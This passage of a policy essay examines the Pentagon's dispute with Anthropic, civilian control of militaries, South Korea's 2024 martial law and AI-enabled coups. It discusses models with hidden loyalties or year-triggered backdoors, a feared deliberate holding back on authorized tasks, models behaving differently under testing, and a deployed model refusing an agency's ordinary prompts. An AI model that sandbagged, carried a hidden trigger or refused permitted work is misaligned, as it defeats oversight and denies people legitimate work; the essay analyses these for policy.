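Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She saw no reason to think that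 a company openly refusing a contract term was planning sabotage.

The law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The government also conceded that no statute let him bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

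The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The 2018 law at issue covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. According to the majority, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The concern was that Anthropic could train a future model to hold back on tasks the Pentagon considers authorized.

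That fear is hard to disprove, because testers may miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. In the May arguments, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Ashley Deeks worries that opaque AI makes the executive harder to check, and here the opacity gave the executive a legal argument. But that argument applies to every large model the Pentagon buys, including Claude's replacements. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models and argued instead that it no longer trusted the company.

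Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with such distrust. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly, while Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

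On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public sign of a decision, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business.

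### The case for "any lawful use"

The government's best argument is about who interprets a limit in a doubtful case. Suppose a contract bans lethal autonomous warfare, and a base commander wants a gun that shoots down attacking drones by itself. The drones have no crews, so the gun seems to be allowed. But it might also hit the truck that launches them, which could have people inside. Somebody has to decide whether the contract allows the gun, perhaps within minutes. If the supplier's lawyers decide, a private company is making part of a military decision.

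Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and the company may have meant the offer as flexibility. But if Michael's account is right, executives would have approved or refused a use of force while officers waited. That would be incompatible with civilian control because the executives, though civilians, were not elected or confirmed to office.

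Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. If a targeting program combined models from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check all five lists before a strike.

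People who like Anthropic's two limits might not like the next company's. In 2022 Elon Musk declined Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the coast of Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. Right or wrong, the decision affected a battle, and Ukrainian voters could not hold him responsible for it.

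### The case for letting suppliers say no

Companies normally choose what to sell, and declining a sale does not stop the government from buying elsewhere. Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers don't. If a manufacturer says a helicopter can't safely lift more than four tons, nobody accuses it of vetoing missions. Amodei similarly described his limit on autonomous warfare as a judgment about what the model could do reliably. The comparison works less well for surveillance, because the better Claude is at sorting through Americans' data, the greater the danger. The surveillance limit was partly a moral and political judgment, as Anthropic openly said.

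The word "lawful" also provides less protection than it seems to. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from Americans' phones on the open market and did not think it needed a warrant. An agency with a few analysts can look up a few people in such data, but with a capable model it could assemble a record of the movements of millions. A practice that legislators tolerated on a small scale would then become mass surveillance without any change in the law.

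The law also places few limits on autonomous weapons. As long as the main limits are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, a promise to follow the law leaves many of the details to the branch that wants to use the weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little. But unlike a contract, a spokesman's statement cannot bind the next secretary.

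But contract limits are also weak protection. According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Claude Gov. If officials had secretly broken the agreement, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak. Hegseth feared a corporate veto, but Anthropic could not have used the contract to veto an operation in progress without first learning what the operation was.

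### Did either side threaten civilian control?

The Pentagon's position easily meets the narrow definition of civilian control, because the president and the defense secretary would make the final decisions within the law. But the earlier contracts also met it, since civilian officials accepted the two limits for almost two years and could have refused them at any time. A fixed limit that officials agree to in advance affects planning much as a weapon's range does. The real-time approval that Michael described would be different, because the company would be judging a particular operation.

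Even a fixed limit can become a veto if the military cannot replace the supplier. In March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, a deadline of about September 1. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that classified work was still moving to other models. A switch of about seven months is fast for the Pentagon, but the war's main air campaign lasted less than 40 days. During that campaign the military could not quickly replace Claude everywhere, though Anthropic also could not turn it off.

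Palantir may have more leverage over the military than Anthropic did. It supplies the Maven platform, and models like Claude are only components of it. Palantir has not publicly fought with Hegseth over forbidden uses, but even a supplier that never refuses anything can become so hard to replace that officials avoid questioning its prices or mistakes.

The dispute's effect on democratic accountability is clearer, and it mostly supports the company's side. Anthropic's executives answer to investors, not voters, so their limits are no substitute for a law. But voters and legislators learned from the dispute which restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed, and the Senate's bills on military AI followed a few months later. The company had set off a fire alarm, in the sense used in earlier sections. Anthropic then faced losses that it estimated at several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Thirty-eight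 employees of major AI companies told Lin that such punishment could discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI openly. It may also discourage other suppliers from voicing doubts.

Anthropic's refusal was like the protest resignations that Risa Brooks discusses. Civilians know when an officer resigns and can appoint a replacement, but an officer who stays and quietly sabotages the plan takes the decision away from them. The government's case depends on the prediction that a company willing to refuse openly might later commit sabotage in secret. That is possible, but open refusal is weak evidence for it, since a company planning sabotage would do better to sign whatever the Pentagon asked for.

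### What rivals agreed to, and what Google did in 2018

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon had accepted a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

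The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far these companies' terms differ from the ones Anthropic rejected. It matters whether a limit applies independently of current law and policy or only repeats them. For example, if a contract bans autonomous weapons "where Pentagon policy requires human control", the Pentagon can loosen the ban by rewriting the policy, without asking the supplier.

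Google's experience suggests that one company's refusal has little effect on what the military eventually does. In 2017 Google began helping Project Maven, which grew into the current system, recognize objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Maven spread through the military. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in early 2025.

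The government did not declare Google a security risk. Maven was then a small project, and the military could manage without Google's help. By 2026 the military was using Claude on classified networks, and almost nobody outside a few large companies could build a comparable model. Google had also left the project altogether, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep nearly all of its military business. Anthropic was treated more harshly even though it objected to less, probably because the Pentagon depended on it more.

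### Influence without a contract clause

A supplier still has influence after usage limits are removed from a contract, because its model may refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. Officials who read a contract before signing it may still discover a refusal only when they need an answer.

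Defaults are harder to notice because the software keeps working. Palantir added features to recheck old intelligence only after the strike on the school in Minab. Designers choose whether a program warns about a ten-year-old record, and that choice may affect more strikes than a usage policy does.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a way to keep such choices under government control. They define decision sovereignty as a state's authority over six parts of an AI-supported decision: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, when versions change, what the system refuses to do, what it records, and who gives final approval. They also list five ways a supplier can weaken that authority without intending harm. The table applies their list to Claude, using the facts in the California case, and adds a possible remedy for each.

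| Source of influence | Claude on Pentagon systems | What a buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions built into the model | Anthropic trains the model, so its choices come with it | Test refusals on realistic tasks before buying |
| Updates | A deployed model stays fixed, and the Pentagon tests each replacement | Keep the right to stay with an old version |
| Threat of withdrawal | Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model but can decline to supply the next one | Keep a second supplier's model tested and ready |
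| Missing information for audits | The Pentagon has the prompts, and Anthropic knows how it trained the model | Require access to both for auditors |
| Users' habits | Staff arrange their work around what one model does well | Hold regular exercises with a different model |

Wei and Shu would treat commercial models as replaceable parts inside a government-owned software layer. This layer would choose the model, apply the rules, keep the logs and require a person's approval before any recommendation becomes an action. If one company withdrew, officials could switch to another company's model and keep the same rules and records.

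Wei and Shu's proposal is an untested design, and they withhold the underlying methods as trade secrets, which fits poorly with their argument for government control. The layer could block a bad answer, but it could not override a model's refusal or reveal a bias that testers missed. A contractor would probably have to build the layer too, and Maven, which already connects models to data and users, belongs to Palantir. State control also would not guarantee civilian control, because a combatant command could own the layer and write all its rules without the defense secretary or Congress seeing them.

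### Who owns the data?

The government can replace a supplier only if it has the rights to whatever the next supplier needs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, explains that the government may gain rights to data when it pays for some or all of a product's development. But private companies produced nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models in 2024, and recent executive orders direct agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible. If a company developed a model with its own money, the Pentagon will usually have to bargain for rights beyond an ordinary license.

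Some agencies buy AI as a service, with the supplier continuously providing outputs. The agency doesn't have to run the system, but the company may then hold the records an investigator would want. GAO also found that companies sometimes introduced AI tools to agencies that had not specified a requirement for AI. An office that starts with a product and then looks for a use lets the supplier influence what the office does, even if the contract permits every lawful use.

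The valuable data in Maven includes analysts' corrections. Each time an analyst changes a label from "missile launcher" to "fuel truck", the correction becomes an example for training a better model. If analysts made a million corrections at ten seconds each, repeating that work for a new supplier would take about 2,800 hours, and many of the people who understood the original images would have moved on. Replacing the supplier becomes much easier if the Pentagon can give the corrections to a rival company. Auditors would also need the corrections to find out which mistakes the software kept making, so the data clause matters for oversight as well as competition.

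The military had this problem with hardware long before AI. It bought the F-35 fighter without securing rights to much of the technical data needed to maintain it, and has depended heavily on Lockheed Martin and its suppliers ever since. In 2023 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, called this "acquisition malpractice". An AI supplier's advantage could grow faster, since every day of use produces more data about how the military works.

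GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. A Pentagon office buying its first model may therefore repeat a mistake another office made the year before, while the seller has negotiated dozens of such deals. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy to require officials to record those lessons.

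## Could an elected leader use obedient AI forces against democracy?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted AI that it could use for anything lawful. Under civilian control, soldiers are likewise expected to carry out every lawful order, but democracies have also relied on them to refuse unlawful ones. A president who wanted to close the legislature, or to stay in office after losing an election, would need help from many people, some of whom might refuse. If software did their jobs, the president might need far fewer people.

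Huntington expected professional officers to serve whichever civilians legitimately hold power, which leaves open what officers should do when those civilians abuse it. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, describes a contradiction in the officers' code. Officers must uphold civilian control by obeying lawful orders, and prevent civilians from misusing the military by disobeying unethical ones. They can't do both when an order is lawful but unethical.

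### What may an American soldier refuse?

Military law punishes troops for disobeying lawful orders, and in wartime the penalty can be death. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers whose clients have doubts about an order, sets out the rules. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. But it doesn't require subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of law, and it normally lets them presume that an order is lawful. Anyone who disobeys an order risks punishment if it turns out to be lawful.

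A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can plead that he was following orders, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. This defense failed for William Calley, the lieutenant convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The court held that even "the most ignorant person in the United States Army in Vietnam" would have known such an order was unlawful, as War on the Rocks recounts.

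Few orders are as clear as that one. Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that military law does not exactly define an unlawful order and has no separate crime of failing to disobey one. He wants Congress to write a definition that includes orders beyond the giver's authority, and to make it a crime to knowingly issue or pass on such an order. He also notes that enlisted members swear to obey the president's orders, while officers swear only to support the Constitution and do their duty. He quotes Mark Hertling, a retired general, who calls officers "constitutional circuit breakers".

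The laws on using troops at home matter most if a president turns against democracy, and some are much clearer than others. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the Army and the Air Force from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act allows it whenever the president "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. A soldier sent into an American city under that act can seldom point to an obvious illegality, because the law depends on the president's own judgment. The law on elections is much clearer. An official who sends troops to a polling place faces up to five years in prison, unless the troops are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States.

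### The video of November 2025

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had all served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video addressed to the troops. "You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who later wrote one of the AI bills described above. By then, President Trump had sent National Guard troops into several cities and begun lethal strikes on boats that his administration said were smuggling drugs. According to press reports, the military followed one strike in September with another that killed survivors clinging to the wreckage, which is close to the manual's example of a clearly illegal order.

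Trump accused the six of sedition. The Justice Department investigated them, but a grand jury declined to indict them, according to WHYY's *Grand jury refuses to indict Democratic lawmakers*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on January 5, 2026, and opened a proceeding that could reduce his retired rank and pension. Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked these measures in February, finding in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that they probably violated the First Amendment. Courts let the military restrict what active troops say, but none had extended those limits to retired members. Hegseth replied online that "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain,'" according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026).

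On appeal, the government argued that Leon's ruling called into question the military's ability to maintain discipline, according to News From The States. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that retired officers who don't want the obligations of military membership must give up the benefits. The judges seemed to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

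Kelly's statement was accurate, but it didn't help a sergeant decide which orders are illegal. The government reasonably worried that if opposition politicians invite troops to doubt their orders in general, some will refuse lawful ones. But Kelly also sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, and punishing him for restating the law could discourage other overseers from speaking to the troops at all.

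The executive also writes many of the legal opinions that a soldier would have to contradict to refuse an order. ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* reports that a classified Justice Department memo on the boat strikes makes it very hard for troops to refuse to take part. POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* suggests that Congress require more openness about such opinions and have refusal cases tried outside the chain of command. The second change would help because the commanders whose orders a soldier questioned may now have a say in prosecuting him.

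### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's democracy depended partly on reluctant soldiers on the night of December 3, 2024. At about 10:30 p.m., President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but it does not let him suspend the Assembly, and he must end martial law if a majority of its 300 members demands it. To force him to end it, 151 legislators had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop them.

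Police closed the gates, let some legislators through for a while, and closed them again. Other legislators climbed the fence. The army's Special Warfare Command sent an elite unit by helicopter, but an officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul withheld clearance because nobody had told him what the flights were for. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight, about 40 minutes late. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building. Assembly staff had piled up furniture inside, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

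Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak's troops did neither. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators, and his former defense minister said the word used was "agents", meaning soldiers, which sounds similar to "legislators" in Korean. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defense Command, testified that he too received an order to bring legislators out, and that he told his reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, said that Yoon told him to help round people up, and that he was then given a list of names but did not act on it.

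At about 1 a.m., all 190 legislators present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later. The Assembly impeached him on December 14, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

Refusal was an important reason for this outcome, but not the only one. To prevent a majority, the soldiers would have had to keep out or remove 40 of the 190 legislators, and they had a little over an hour between landing and the vote. Arriving 40 minutes earlier would have given them over 50% more time, and fewer legislators would have been inside when they landed. The officer who held up the helicopters may therefore have mattered as much as the commanders who later held back. He only had to insist on an ordinary rule about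 flight requests, not decide that the president was breaking the law.

Most people obeyed at least in part. The police closed the gates, the pilots flew, and the soldiers broke into the building. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote both to citizens' resistance and to how passively soldiers and police carried out their duties. Thousands of people had gathered outside, and some of them blocked military vehicles. The planning was also poor, and many soldiers did not know their mission until they arrived. Yoon claimed that he had only meant to warn the opposition and had therefore sent a small force. If so, the people he sent had less to refuse, though Kwak's and Cho's testimony is evidence against his claim. A better-prepared leader might have succeeded with the same officers.

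Automated forces would have changed some of that night's steps much more than others.

| Step | What people did | What automation could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the helicopters | An officer asked about their purpose and waited | Software could approve a correctly formatted request at once |
| Closing the gates | Police let some legislators in | Cameras could recognize legislators and alert guards at every entrance |
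| Finding politicians to arrest | An intelligence official did not help | A model could search phone and camera data in minutes |
| Clearing the chamber | Commanders did not press the order | Little soon, because pulling people out of a crowded room without killing them is hard for robots |
| Ending martial law | Legislators voted | Nothing, if they could still meet |

The office work is the easiest to automate, though armed robots in the chamber would be more frightening. A government could prevent a delay like the one over the helicopters with scheduling software that nobody would think of as a weapon. But Kwak and Yoon could dispute what was said in a telephone call, whereas an instruction to software normally leaves a record. That record would have helped investigators, provided that the president's office didn't hold the only copy.

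### Could AI replace a coup's helpers?

The best-known argument that AI could make such attempts easier comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. All three work at or with Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that each group can refuse to help. If AI becomes able to do most of this work, a leader who controls the AI will no longer need these people's consent.

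Capable AI would not be enough for a coup, because software that followed the constitution would be no use to a coup leader. The paper therefore focuses on how a few people might gain control of the AI. A head of state could openly order that military systems obey him personally. A small group could also keep sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking or designing weapons, so that nobody else could match the group's capabilities.

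AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A developer's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to behave normally in every test but later serve one person. If the company used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. Part of this is already possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But the trigger and the task were simple, and nobody has publicly shown a model that can recognize a political crisis and secretly take one person's side.

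A coup leader would not have to automate the whole army. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with the paper's first author, describes how plotters without AI have often succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters hurry to seize the broadcasting station. A few automated units that are certain to obey could have a similar effect by convincing everyone else that the coup will succeed.

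One objection is that people would still have to charge the batteries, repair the drones and keep the data centers running. That dependence is a good reason to doubt that a leader could rule through machines for years against a hostile population, but it offers less protection on the first night of a takeover. Yoon's martial law lasted only about six hours. A mechanic who learns the next morning what his drones were used for can go on strike, but by then soldiers may have arrested the legislators.

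Legislators could use their own AI to detect preparations for a coup, and governors or judges could use theirs to organize a response. But Congress doesn't own any armed drones, so the number of separate organizations that control the armed systems matters more. If the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each run their own, built by different companies, a president needs all three to cooperate or at least stand aside. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would reduce the number of officers whose agreement a president needs, though it may well be better for fighting a war, and there is no evidence that anyone intends it for use at home.

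Force also doesn't create legitimacy, so taxpayers, judges and local officials may ignore a leader who has closed the legislature, however capable his machines are. Yoon seems to have understood this, since he ended martial law after the vote even though his soldiers were still armed. But an elected leader starts with legitimacy and millions of supporters. He might need force against only a few people for a few hours, and could then hold an election on his own terms.

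One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in an online comment that the coup leader would also be in danger, because he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and would have few people left to restrain it if it pursued some other goal. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious, and everyone else would also bear the consequences.

No army could stage a coup with AI alone today. American military AI in 2026 mostly analyzes information and recommends targets, and people still move the troops. The argument is stronger as a warning about gradual change. As software shrinks military staffs, a president needs far fewer people to cooperate, even if nobody is planning a coup.

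### Software that refuses

If software takes over soldiers' jobs, engineers could try to give it a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even against their users' wishes. The law would give these agents duties but not the rights of a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this to the state, arguing that before a government entrusts agents with its powers, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

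An earlier online essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, limited the idea to "some defined set" of rules, so the proposal does not require an agent to know every law. For armed forces, the set could be a short list, such as bans on helping to detain legislators on their way to a vote or to send troops to polling places. According to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the proposal mainly concerns agents that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. That would cover the office work in Seoul, such as clearing flights and tracing politicians, which is also the work governments can automate first.

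Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the proposal workable, because Spanish law already recognizes entities that have duties without being legal persons. She is less confident about the technical part, because an agent could appear to respect the law while testers are watching and break it once supervision weakens. Testing also seems least reliable for constitutional crises, because nobody can stage a convincing one thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

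One question is who decides what the law means. Suppose a president invokes the Insurrection Act and orders drones to watch a city and block its main roads. If the software accepts the Justice Department's reading of the law, a secret memo will be enough to make it comply. If it relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has in effect decided a constitutional question, which is a much greater power than Anthropic exercised by writing limits into its contracts. Courts have the best claim to decide, but the software would usually have to wait days or weeks for a ruling. That delay is acceptable for an order to close a legislature but would be disastrous for an order to shoot down an incoming missile.

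Even perfect obedience to the law would leave large gaps, because some laws let the president decide. AI forces that followed the Insurrection Act to the letter would go into the city when the president said he considered it necessary. Law-following software would be more useful against an order like Yoon's, since the South Korean constitution gives a president no power over the Assembly under martial law. Such software therefore works best where legislators have already written firm rules. Congress could write more of these, for example by barring autonomous systems from any operation against its own members, the courts or an election.

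The other weakness is that whoever controls the software can change it. Replacing thousands of reluctant soldiers would take a president months and attract attention, but an official with the right access could retrain a model, or switch to another supplier's, and update every copy overnight. A rule against helping with a coup would be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", but a supplier might leave the rule out to avoid an argument with its customer.

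Congress could make such changes harder by borrowing from the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Changing the software's list of forbidden orders would require two digital keys, one held by the Pentagon and the other by people the president can't dismiss, such as a panel of judges. Inspectors could regularly check that the version in use matches the approved one. A president might still order engineers to bypass this requirement, but he would need their help, and they could refuse.

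Commanders will worry more about software that refuses lawful orders. Suppose it handles 100,000 orders a year, of which ten are clearly unlawful. If it refuses nine of those ten and one in every thousand lawful orders, it will refuse about 109 orders a year, about 100 of them by mistake. Officers would soon demand a way to override it, and a coup leader could use the same override. But if the duty to refuse covered only the 500 or so orders that involve force inside the country, the same error rate would produce a mistaken refusal about once every two years. Officers could tolerate that, and refusals would be rare enough for somebody to investigate each one.

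Software that refused in this way would not weaken civilian control, because civilian control has never required anyone to carry out an unlawful order. It would become a threat if it could do more than refuse. If it locked the president out of other weapons, or sent drones to protect the legislature, it would be using force without orders from any civilian. When General Milley seemed to claim a veto over a nuclear launch, he could at least explain himself to a Senate committee. The safer design would stop, record the order, notify an inspector general and the congressional leadership, and leave everything else to people.

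Congress could also reserve certain jobs for people, a safeguard that would not depend on anyone's skill at training models. For example, it could require human crews and dispatchers for any use of force at home, even where machines would be cheaper. The military would lose some efficiency, but only in operations that should be rare anyway. A president who wanted to misuse those forces would still have to persuade people like the officer in Seoul who asked what the helicopters were for.
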